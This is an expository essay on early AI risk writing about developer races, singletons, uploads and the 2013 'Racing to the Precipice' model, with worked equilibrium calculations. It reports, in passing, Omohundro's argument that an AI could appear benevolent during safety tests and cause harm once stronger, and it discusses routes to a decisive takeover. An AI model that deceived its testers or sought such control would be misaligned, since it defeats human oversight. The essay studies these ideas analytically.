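# Race dynamics and multipolar competition in AI risk writing before 2019

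## What early writers meant by races, singletons and uploads

In an AI race, developers or states compete to build advanced AI first. Between the early 1990s and 2018, a fairly small number of futurists, economists and philosophers wrote about such races. They asked whether racing would make developers careless, whether one power or many would emerge, and what an economy of copied human minds would be like. The systems they had in mind did not exist, so they reasoned from economics, evolutionary theory, game theory and the history of nuclear weapons.

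### Who was writing

In the 1990s these writers were individuals with other jobs. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented his best-known essay on the subject at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. A year later Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, published an article on copied minds in the futurist magazine *Extropy*. The circle around the magazine, known as the extropians, had run a mailing list since 1991. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), credited the list with many ideas that Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in public.

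Academics mostly avoided the subject. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote in *The Singularity* that the discussion had taken place largely in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the Singularity Institute, and he suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off. The Singularity Institute was an independent group that hoped to make the consequences of very fast AI progress good. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Yudkowsky was its best-known researcher. The main academic centre for the subject was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed.

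The two institutes worked closely together. *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011) had one author from each, and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute wrote about arms races with Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute. So when several of these texts agree, the agreement is often among the same few people, and the number of texts overstates how many people reached the view independently.

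From about 2016, AI companies and governance scholars joined the discussion. In slides for a machine-learning conference, the governance scholar Allan Dafoe quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, who had warned in January 2017 of a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening". Another AI company, GoodAI, took up the subject publicly in *Avoiding the Precipice* (2017).

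### The vocabulary

The oldest of the terms is the intelligence explosion, very fast progress that begins once AI systems can improve AI systems. It comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

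Chalmers separated this from a speed explosion, in which the machines think faster without getting any cleverer, and quoted an illustration that Yudkowsky had published in 1996. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of their designers' working time. Two years after AI systems reach human level and take over the design work, their speed doubles. The next two years of work then take them one calendar year, the next two take six months, and the whole infinite series adds up to four years:

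2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Physics would stop the process somewhere, as Chalmers pointed out, and Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. The toy model still shows why people who worried about races cared about explosions. If two developers follow this schedule one year apart, then three years after the leader starts, its machines run at four times human speed and the follower's run at twice human speed. Nine months later, the figures are sixteen and two. The leader is still one year ahead, but its speed advantage has grown from a factor of two to a factor of eight.

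A gap like that might give whoever is ahead a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, used the phrase for a lead in technology and other areas large enough to allow complete world domination. The lead required depends on the period. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating everyone takes more than being able to threaten them with destruction.

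The usual example, the American monopoly on atomic bombs just after 1945, is contested. On *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group page posted by KatjaGrace (2014), one commenter argued that the United States could have used its few bombs to take over the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would not have collapsed over a few cities. Grace added that even if the country as a whole could have taken over the world, a small group within it would have found it hard. This is directly relevant to AI because the leader may be a single company.

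If someone gained such an advantage and used it, the result could be a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone had adopted and that enforced itself. It can also contain many different people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. In Bostrom's account, every version can solve problems of coordination across the whole world. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.

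The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar outcome, in which several powers or many AI systems coexist after advanced AI is developed and none controls the rest. Grace (2015) described it in a workshop notice, *Event*, as a society that continues to contain many similarly influential agents. For example, the world would be multipolar if five countries each ran their own superintelligent systems and none could disarm the others.

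Uploads are a different way advanced AI might arrive. An upload is a human mind copied from a brain into software, which some writers call a "whole brain emulation", or "em" for short. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that scientists learn how each small unit of the brain responds to its neighbours while still having little idea how the whole brain works. They take one brain apart, record every unit and connection, and run the resulting model on a computer. If the model is good enough, it would behave as the original person did. Hanson compared this to moving a program onto a new machine without understanding the program.

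Uploads matter economically because they are software, which is easy to copy. Hanson gives the example of an uploaded contract lawyer. A copy of her does not have to be raised or sent to law school, and it can start work at once. If she is willing to keep making copies, a large share of all contract lawyers could end up being copies of her.

A Nash equilibrium, a term from game theory, is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two teams each decide whether to spend a year testing their system. The first to finish wins a prize worth 10, and the other gets nothing. If both test, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5 on average. If only one team tests, the other is certain to finish first but runs a 30 percent risk of an accident that leaves both with nothing, so skipping is worth 7 to it. If both skip, each can expect 3.5.

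A team therefore does better by skipping tests whatever its rival does. It gets 7 rather than 5 if the rival tests, and 3.5 rather than nothing if the rival skips. Both teams skipping is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would be better off if both tested. If the accident risk were 60 percent, however, skipping while the rival tests would be worth only 4, less than the 5 from testing, so mutual testing would be a second equilibrium. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out the equilibrium of a more general race of this kind.

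The 30 percent version is also a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each does better by not holding back. Bostrom gave arms races as an example and noted that they are costly even when no war follows.

### Vinge on why bans would fail

Proposals to give up dangerous machines are older than computers. lukeprog's timeline opens with Samuel Butler, who in 1863 urged people to destroy every machine before machines became their masters. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected machines of greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought attempts to prevent them would fail even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Every advance in automation brings an advantage that is "economic, military, even artistic",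 he argued, so a law or custom against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Vinge then considered a milder response: building the machines but putting rules into their minds, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He believed that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would therefore favour the more dangerous machines. This is an early form of the safety–speed tradeoff, later writers' assumption that effort spent on safety delays a developer or weakens its product.

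Neither idea was quite new in 1993. lukeprog quotes a 1966 text by an author named Cade, who expected nations to face a dilemma over superhuman machines. A government that restricted its machine's data would get worse decisions from it, while one that did not would in effect hand the country over to it. Cade expected somebody to build such a machine anyway, because a nation under one would soon dominate the rest. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, from the same year, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers. Vinge's argument is more general, since it requires only rivals who gain from automation, not a Cold War.

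Vinge's argument is short, and he claimed more than he showed. The argument is strong when some countries ban a technology and others don't, because the others do get it first. It is much weaker against a ban that all governments want and enforce together, because the "someone else" would then have to be a person or group hiding from all of them. Vinge asserted that progress would continue even then, but he gave no historical case of a ban that failed, and the only prohibitions he mentioned came from fiction. His conclusion depends on the unstated premise that no authority can bind everybody or, in Bostrom's later vocabulary, that there is no singleton.

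By 2009, this reasoning had nonetheless become a standard reply to calls for regulation, and people sometimes cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation to support it. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examines how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds.

Vinge blamed "humans' natural competitiveness" for making the outcome inevitable, but he added that people still set the starting conditions. He suggested enlarging human intelligence with computers as another route, though he was not sure that this would be safer. In the magazine version of the essay, he worried that it would create "a rather sinister elite" of creatures that had evolved to see competition as deadly.

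### Three questions

Discussions of competition and AI tend to run together three questions that have separate answers:

- How do developers behave before advanced AI exists?
- How many powers remain once it does?
- What does competition among the resulting minds do over time?

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, touch on races, singletons and uploads within about a page. They describe developers who "throw caution to the wind" to be first. They then describe a later economy in which places that protect digital workers from mistreatment lose business to places that don't, and in which evolutionary pressures push in directions nobody chose. They suggest it might help to favour a path on which one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage and can, if necessary, stabilise the world.

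Races, singletons and upload economies need not occur together. A reckless race could end in a near tie and leave a multipolar world, and a singleton could be created by treaty without a race. Hanson's uploads would compete for work even if nobody had raced to create them, so someone could find the upload economy alarming but think the danger of racing exaggerated, or the reverse.

The answers do influence one another, though. The 2013 race model assumes that the first AI will be very powerful and transformative, which suggests that whoever builds it will be in charge afterwards. If coming second were nearly as good as coming first, teams would have much less reason to cut corners. Shulman (2011), in the extended abstract written with Armstrong, described an AI arms race as possibly "winner-take-all" because small differences in research progress might produce enormous military ones. Bostrom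 and colleagues raise the possibility that the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could end destructive competition later, but the prospect of winning that advantage is also a reason to race harder now.

### Main texts, 1993 to 2019

- March 1993: Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity*
- March 1994: Hanson, *If Uploads Come First*
- 1998: Hanson, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*
- 2004: Bostrom, *The Future of Human Evolution*
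- 2005: Bostrom, *What is a Singleton?*
- 2008: Yudkowsky, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*
- Late 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky's online debate on the intelligence explosion, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) later issued as a book
- 2009: Shulman, *Arms control and intelligence explosions*
- 2010: Chalmers, *The Singularity*
- January 2011: Salamon and Bostrom, *The Intelligence Explosion*
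- April 2011: Shulman and Armstrong, extended abstract on AI arms races
- October 2013: Armstrong and colleagues, *Racing to the Precipice* (journal version Armstrong and colleagues, 2016)
- 2014: Bostrom, *Superintelligence*
- 2014: Scott Alexander, *Meditations on Moloch*
- 2016: Hanson, *The Age of Em*
- 2016: Bostrom and colleagues, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first version
- September 2017: GoodAI, *Avoiding the Precipice*
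- February 2019: Zwetsloot and Dafoe, *Thinking About Risks From AI*

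## The case that racing developers will cut safety

In 1993 Vinge claimed that competition would favour machines with fewer safety rules, but he did not work out how much caution rivals would give up, or under what conditions. Shulman, Armstrong and later Bostrom took up that problem between 2009 and 2013, beginning with a comparison to nuclear weapons and ending with a small game-theoretic model. In the model, developers can choose to run a large risk of an accident even when they know exactly how dangerous their work is and would lose everything if an accident happened.

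### The 2009 paper and who wrote it

*Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman's conference paper of July 2009, warns in fewer than 2,000 words that an intelligence explosion might move too fast for biological humans to deliberate about it at length or supervise it. Several authors therefore wanted regulation to slow the field down beforehand, but competition between jurisdictions threatened that plan. The paper apparently also gave a reason for hope. The wiki entry *Regulation and AI Risk*, by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, summarises it as arguing that advanced AI would be so destabilising that world leaders might cooperate more than usual.

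Citations of the paper differ on who wrote it. The bibliography entry that reproduces its abstract and Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* both name Shulman alone. But MIRI's list of its own publications names both Shulman and Armstrong, as do the wiki entry and Tomasik's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). MIRI was Shulman's institute, so its list deserves some weight. A mix-up is also possible, because lukeprog's list of Shulman's publications included a forthcoming paper with Armstrong under a very similar title, *Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions*. The answer doesn't affect the argument, since both men signed the next paper.

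### Private gains and shared accidents

In their 2011 extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong listed three ways in which a race to an intelligence explosion might differ from the race to the atomic bomb. A small research lead could become an enormous military lead, the research itself could cause a catastrophe, and a treaty would be harder to verify. The argument about safety comes from the risk of catastrophe during research.

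Most of the danger from nuclear weapons lay in using them rather than developing them. Manhattan Project scientists did consider whether a test might start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone, but informal calculations convinced them that this was extremely improbable. A more formal analysis supported their conclusion, but it was done only after the tests. As Shulman and Armstrong pointed out, it would have protected nobody if the first calculations had been wrong. Because the scientists thought the risk was tiny, the episode is poor evidence about whether leaders would delay a decisive military advantage to avoid a serious chance of global catastrophe.

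Shulman and Armstrong thought that AI developers might well face a serious chance of building a dangerous system. They relied on an argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that having more resources and being able to defend itself would help a system achieve almost any goal. Such a system could appear benevolent during safety tests, while it was weak, and do great harm once it was stronger. Shulman and Armstrong thought that people could very probably avoid this if they had plenty of time and made a careful, centralised effort, since they could drop a dangerous line of research in favour of a safer one. In a race they might have neither the time nor the central control.

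The core claim is that one party would get the benefits of being first, while an accident would threaten all of humanity. Suppose that a country with 4 percent of the world's people can take a shortcut that adds one percentage point to the chance of human extinction. Its own citizens would make up only 4 percent of the expected deaths, but it would keep all the benefits of finishing first. Its rivals face the same choice, so all of them may take shortcuts that each would like to forbid the others from taking.

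This holds only "insofar as tradeoffs between speed and safety existed", as Shulman and Armstrong put it. They gave two examples of such tradeoffs, from what they called a first-pass analysis. Giving AI systems more computing power would let them think faster or run in more copies, which would speed up progress but leave humans unable to supervise them in detail. Systems that have to act at that speed also need decision procedures general enough to handle almost anything, which makes their behaviour harder to predict and constrain. Both examples are plausible, but neither measures how much speed a careful developer loses.

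They also described a selection effect in which the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitudes to it, would be more likely to take the lead. This can happen even if nobody knowingly accepts a large risk. If ten developers make honest estimates of the same danger and some guess too high and others too low, the developer with the lowest guess has the least reason to slow down, so the leader is likely to have underestimated the danger.

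There is a little evidence that people whose decisions could matter did reason competitively. Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy and asked whether the US military might try to prevent it. In a footnote that Tomasik quotes, he reported a consensus that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. On this reasoning, the American government would see Chinese AI as far riskier than American AI. This was only one conversation about a hypothetical case, but the reasoning matches what Shulman and Armstrong expected.

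Bostrom added in *Superintelligence* that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI, which would make them less safe. Tomasik, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, accepted that races encourage risk-taking but found this further point inconclusive, because rivals would also keep quiet about how to make AI more capable. Secrecy would therefore slow everybody down as well as reduce safety, and he could not tell which effect was larger. He also noted that people welcome such competition in ordinary markets because it speeds up innovation, but that it becomes a problem when the innovation is risky, as he thought general AI was.

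The 2011 abstract is about states. One commenter asked whether a corporate arms race deserved consideration too. Tomasik expected governments to take over the leading projects eventually, and thought a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West race among a dozen private AI developers", for whom compromise might be impossible. The later model doesn't distinguish between companies and countries, since its "teams" can be either.

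In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong announced a model of an AI race that they planned to present in a full paper. The risk of catastrophe would depend on the number of competitors, the random variation in development times, how much speed competitors could gain by taking more risk, and how strongly each one wanted to be the first to develop safe AI. MIRI's publication list has no paper under the title that lukeprog gave as forthcoming. A model with much the same variables appeared in October 2013 in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Shulman and Armstrong wrote with Bostrom.

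### The 2013 model

Armstrong and colleagues imagine n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c somewhere between 0 and μ. Every value in that range is equally likely, and one team's value has no bearing on another's. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That team's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

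A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model excludes enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

A team that goes from total safety to none adds exactly 1 to its score, so μ measures differences in ability relative to the most a team can gain by neglecting safety. If μ is 10, two teams will usually differ in ability by much more than 1, and cutting corners will rarely change who wins, whereas if μ is 0.1, cutting corners largely determines the winner. μ replaces two of the four factors from 2011, the noise and the exchange rate.

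Suppose team A has capability 0.9 and chooses safety 0.8, while team B has capability 0.6 and chooses safety 0.3. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.3, so B wins, and there is a 70 percent chance of disaster. If A had cut its safety to 0.5, it would have won with a score of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would have fallen to 50 percent. A developer who says it must race because its rivals are worse could be right in a case like this, although B can say the same about any rival more reckless than itself.

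"Racing to the Precipice" looks for the Nash equilibrium of this race in three versions, which differ in what the teams know about capabilities. Teams face the same tradeoff in all three. Winning at safety level s is worth s to a team, and a rival's win at the same safety level is worth s(1 − e), so a team gains the difference, se, by winning in the rival's place. Cutting its precautions slightly lets a team get that gain a little more often, but slightly raises the risk of disaster whenever it would have won anyway.

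### If nobody knows any team's capability

In the no-information version, teams do not even know their own capability. They are all in the same position, so they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, however many teams there are, which is worth ε × se/μ to it. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the extra danger costs it ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

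se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the teams choose total safety and there is no risk. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, safety is 0.50. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach such a point by each reducing its precautions a little in response to the other. The steps follow from the formula's logic. Suppose both teams start with total safety, and each expects a payoff of 0.50. One team's best move is to cut its safety to about 0.82, which raises its chance of winning from a half to two-thirds and its expected payoff to 0.54. The other team's best reply is to cut its safety to 0.70. The first then goes to 0.62, the other to 0.57, and so on towards 0.50. There, each team expects a payoff of 0.25, half what it started with, and neither can improve its position alone.

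Competing teams stop cutting precautions well before they reach zero, because a disaster also ruins the team that causes it. Weaker precautions make winning worth less, so each further cut benefits the team less.

### If each team knows only its own capability

In the private-information version, a team with capability x chooses a safety level s(x). On the assumption that the score, x − s(x), rises with capability, the most capable team always wins. A team with capability x therefore wins with probability (x/μ)^(n−1), the chance that all n − 1 rivals are less capable.

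If the team lowers its safety by ε, it overtakes any rival that is very slightly more capable. How many it can expect to overtake depends on how closely the scores are packed, and so on s′(x), the rate at which safety rises with capability. Its chance of winning goes up by

ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / [(1 − s′(x))μ^(n−1)]

As before, multiply this by se to get the gain. The cost is ε times the probability of winning anyway, which is ε(x/μ)^(n−1). Setting the two equal and cancelling leaves

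s(x) × e(n − 1) = x(1 − s′(x))

and the solution is a straight line:

s(x) = x/K, where K = en − e + 1

K is the capability at which a team can afford total safety, and above it s stays at 1. With two teams and e = 1, for example, K is 2, so a team with capability 1 takes half of the possible precautions and a very weak team takes almost none. Averaging over the winner's possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster:

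- 1 − μn/((n + 1)K) if μ is less than K
- Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) if μ is K or more

### If every team knows every capability

In the public-information version, the top team wins, and its safety depends on Δ, the gap in capability between it and the team in second place. Suppose the top team chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up has to make up the gap as well, so it needs a safety level below s − Δ, and winning is then worth less than s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It will therefore not bother to compete as long as

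s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without provoking a challenge, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety if the gap is larger than e. For example, with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. The runner-up would have to choose a safety level below 0.2 to win, and it can get 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by standing aside.

Averaging over the possible gaps gives the probability of disaster:

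- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is less than e
- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) if μ is e or more

### Worked numbers

These are the probabilities of disaster that the formulas give for some sample values.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
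| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.27 |

In every row, the teams are safest when they have no information. Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true knowledge. They thought the no-information case was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would achieve it.

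It is less clear whether private or public information is worse. "Racing to the Precipice" describes private information as safer at full enmity, but by the paper's own formulas this is true only when μ is above 1. At or below 1 the two risks are identical, so they match in the first and third rows. The difference becomes large when ability matters much more than corner-cutting. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 10, the risk is about 0.01 with private information and 0.10 with public information. With private information, only weak teams cut corners, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows. With public information, the winner can be dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in ability.

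At low enmity the order can reverse, as it does in the fifth row. As e shrinks towards zero, the risk disappears with no information or with public information. With private information, two teams and μ = 1, it falls only to one in three, even though the teams hardly care who wins. Each team expects that if it took full precautions, it could lose to a less capable and less careful rival, so it prefers to cut corners and win. Better relations would not remove this fear, though credible evidence about the rival's precautions might.

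With public information, adding teams raises the risk. The same is true with no information, unless μ is large enough for total safety. With private information, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises it from 0.56 to 0.72 when μ is 1, but lowers it from 0.047 to 0.040 when μ is 4. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only teams with low capability take risks, and that the winner is less likely to have low capability when there are more teams.

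That explanation doesn't quite fit the arithmetic at μ = 4. Adding teams also raises K, the capability a team needs before it can choose total safety, from 1.5 to 3. A winner with incomplete precautions is therefore more common with five teams (24 percent of races) than with two (14 percent). But in those races the best of five teams tends to be only just below K, so it causes a disaster one time in six, compared with one time in three when there are two teams. The explanation is fully right only when μ is above about 4.8.

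The exception is also small and would be a poor reason to want more competitors. At this level of enmity, it begins when μ is about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5 percent, and it never lowers the risk by more than about 1.7 percentage points. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the same change from two teams to five more than doubles the risk, from 12 percent to 27 percent.

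### Assumptions that decide the answer

Some of these results come close to restating the model's assumptions. Safety only lowers a team's score, so precautions can never help a team win, and a team with no rivals has no reason to skip them. Enmity multiplies the gain from winning, so more enmity was bound to mean more risk. The effect of μ is also built in, because μ is defined by how little teams gain from cutting corners. These results therefore shouldn't persuade someone who doubts that racing makes developers careless.

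One reader questioned the model's subtraction in a thread called *AI arms race*, posted around 2017 on the discussion site LessWrong, where one of the paper's authors joined the discussion. The reader expected a system that lets useless or malicious programs thrive inside it to work badly too, so teams would need some kinds of safety to be effective at all. The model also leaves out the customers a company may lose if it has a record of accidents. Only evidence from real developers can settle whether safety work slows them down on balance.

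The model's assumption of a single winner matters just as much. There is one prize, and a losing team gets only 1 − e. Another reader in the thread argued that "arms race" was the wrong name, since each side in an arms race wants to stay ahead in case of a fight, while these teams only want to reach a destination first. Someone replied that large technology companies were already competing over less advanced systems, because having the best AI so far is useful in itself. If so, there are many prizes along the way, and coming second on one of them is not a total loss.

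Each team also picks its safety level only once and keeps it until somebody has built the AI. A reader objected that a lab's investment in safety may change radically over time, and may rise a lot if its leaders come to believe that their current or near-term work could cause an existential catastrophe. This is a good objection, especially to the claim that knowing one's own capability increases the danger. In the model, a team that learns it is strong or weak learns nothing about how dangerous its AI is, but in practice it might learn both from the same test results.

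Every team has the same enmity towards every other, whereas real developers trust some rivals more than others. There is no regulator either, and a reader of *AI arms race* suggested adding one. In the no-information case this is easy to do. Suppose a regulator can see each team's safety level and charges it p times its shortfall, 1 − s, whether or not it wins. The cost of a small cut rises from 1/n to 1/n + p, and safety rises to

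s = (μ/e)(1/n + p)

up to the maximum of 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk was 0.50. A charge of p = 0.5 removes it entirely, and in equilibrium nobody pays anything, because nobody falls short. The hard part is in the assumption that the regulator can see what the teams are doing and make them pay.

Some of the model's simplifications understate the danger rather than exaggerate it. The model counts only the teams' payoffs, leaving out the bystanders who were central to the 2011 argument. If teams cut corners even when they count every disaster as a total loss to themselves, developers who expect to survive one, or who see it mainly as other people's problem, should cut more. The model also leaves out the selection effect, because every team knows its own probability of disaster exactly. If teams had only estimates, the winner would tend to be one that had underestimated the risk.

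Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They listed possible refinements, including fuzzy information about capabilities, enmities that differ between teams, uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes, and a process that unfolds over time, but thought the simple model "enough to gain useful insights". They were a little more cautious in the abstract of the 2016 article, where they wrote that the results point towards ways of making AI development safer "should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis". They gave no method for measuring μ or e, so a figure such as 0.67 is not an estimate of the danger in any actual race.

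### What the algebra adds

The model is most useful for limiting the argument, since it shows that rivalry alone does not produce a reckless race. In the no-information case, even teams that detest each other choose total safety as long as μ is at least n. They become careless when they are closely matched and skipping precautions gives a real advantage. This is more specific than the 2011 argument and gives observers conditions to look for. Only the product of enmity and the number of teams, en, appears in the formula, so halving the enmity between four teams has the same effect as merging them into two.

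When information is public, the important quantity is the leader's margin, and the leader's precautions rise in exact proportion to it. A leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions, while one that is far enough ahead can be completely safe even against a hostile rival. The direction of this effect is easy to guess, though perhaps not the exact proportion. The effect of information was harder to guess. It is also the result I would trust least without support from other models, because it depends on the assumption that teams move once and learn nothing about danger.

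Readers of *AI arms race* also complained that nothing in the model is specific to AI, which could be replaced with an easy way to bioengineer anything, or with a "super death ray of doom". A defender of the paper answered that coming second in a nuclear arms race is not so bad, and that it was unclear what safety the nuclear powers would have been skimping on. The critic replied that nobody would have wanted to come second to Hitler. The defender conceded that the model fits many problems, but still suspected that it fits AI more naturally than most. The paper itself presents the model as applicable to other technology races. The case that racing for AI in particular is dangerous therefore has to rest on arguments outside the model, about accidents and about how much the winner would gain.

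Another reader concluded that if fewer and friendlier teams are safer, "we should hope for a monopoly on AI", with one rich organisation buying up the smaller ones. The paper does recommend encouraging teams to merge. But its model counts only an accident in the winner's project as a disaster, and ignores what a successful winner might do to people outside the race. Two years earlier, Shulman and Armstrong had written that a country with a monopoly on an intelligence explosion might use it to make its own position permanent, and that one possible result was permanent totalitarianism.

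## The case that one power will end up in charge

The kind of permanent monopoly Shulman and Armstrong feared needs a winner that nobody can catch up with or overthrow. Bostrom thought such a world order would probably form eventually, and Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project could gain that position within weeks. Hanson agreed that new kinds of minds could make the economy grow far faster, but he doubted that one project would keep the growth to itself.

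### Bostrom's singleton hypothesis

Some of the singletons Bostrom described would be hard to recognise. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, he would count those cultures together as one agency. A superintelligent machine might also enforce a few background conditions, such as security, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

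Bostrom thought a good singleton could end arms races, keep evolution from producing ways of life that nobody would choose, and prevent extreme inequality. A state or small group that won the race to superintelligence might harm everybody else or take an enormous share of the world's resources, and might become a singleton by doing so. Bostrom suggested that a singleton created deliberately beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

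The main danger is that the singleton turns out badly. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, its rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people can leave, and more successful countries provide an example to copy. A bad singleton would have none of these remedies, because no society would exist outside it. Bostrom wrote that "All the eggs are in one basket," but noted that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within itself as insurance. That depends on the singleton being good in the first place, so it protects against stagnation and honest mistakes more than against tyranny.

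Bostrom called the hypothesis "more likely true than not" partly because people have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to international organisations, and a single order would be the next step. This is weak evidence, because the number of independent states has risen since 1945 even as international bodies multiplied. Large empires have broken up, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193. Bostrom also expected better surveillance and lie detection to make central control easier, though he thought encryption might make it harder.

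A stronger reason to expect a singleton eventually follows from Bostrom's remark that one, once formed, might last forever. If so, a divided world would have a new chance to unite each century and would stay united once it did. Even if that chance were only 5 percent per century, the cumulative chance would pass one half after 14 centuries. Bostrom could therefore be right in the long run, but we would still know little about what happens when advanced AI arrives. The reasoning also fails if people settle space so widely that nobody can rule all of them, because the division would then be permanent. Anyone who expects AI to produce a singleton soon needs a separate argument about the size of the leader's advantage.

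### Yudkowsky's runaway project

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) argued about whether one project could gain that advantage by itself. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that can be used to improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and eventually emerges with costs so low that it can dominate most industries.

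He thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw very early that people could use computers to build better tools for building tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed.

Yudkowsky answered that too little of Engelbart's progress came from his own team. If a team produces 1 percent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up its total progress by only half a percent. The other 99 percent comes from chip makers, power companies and other scientists, whose work the team cannot improve.

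He borrowed a number from nuclear physics, k, to explain what would have to change. In a reactor, k is the number of new fissions that each fission causes. In AI, it would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and the total never passes two improvements. If k is above 1, the process keeps growing until something else stops it.

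Suppose each improvement leads to 1.2 more across an industry, but only half of those happen inside the company that made the first. The industry's progress then compounds. Within the company, each improvement leads to only 0.6 more, so one that it keeps secret results in a total of 2.5 improvements, counting the first, before the process dies out. To keep pulling further ahead of everyone else, the company has to make a much larger share of the follow-on improvements itself.

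Yudkowsky illustrated this with uploads, in a world that already had molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). One team gets its uploads working a day before its rivals, and the uploads run at ten thousand times human speed. In an hour they do about a year's work, which might let them reach a hundred thousand times human speed. At that speed, they would do more than ten years' work in the next hour. He did not expect this particular future, and noted that the first uploads would give no special advantage if they arrived while computers were still slow. His point was that races become less stable when competitors can make everything they need themselves.

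Yudkowsky thought improvements in AI would be especially likely to stay with whoever made them. An AI could rewrite its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with a different design. Two AIs that learned separately would also store their knowledge in incompatible forms. He pointed out that AI programmers in 2008 rarely bought ready-made knowledge from one another and usually had each program learn from the data again.

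Sharing might also fail to keep rivals level. Yudkowsky thought it would probably be enough with nanotechnology, but that with AI, one further discovery could give a single participant the option of taking over even after years of sharing.

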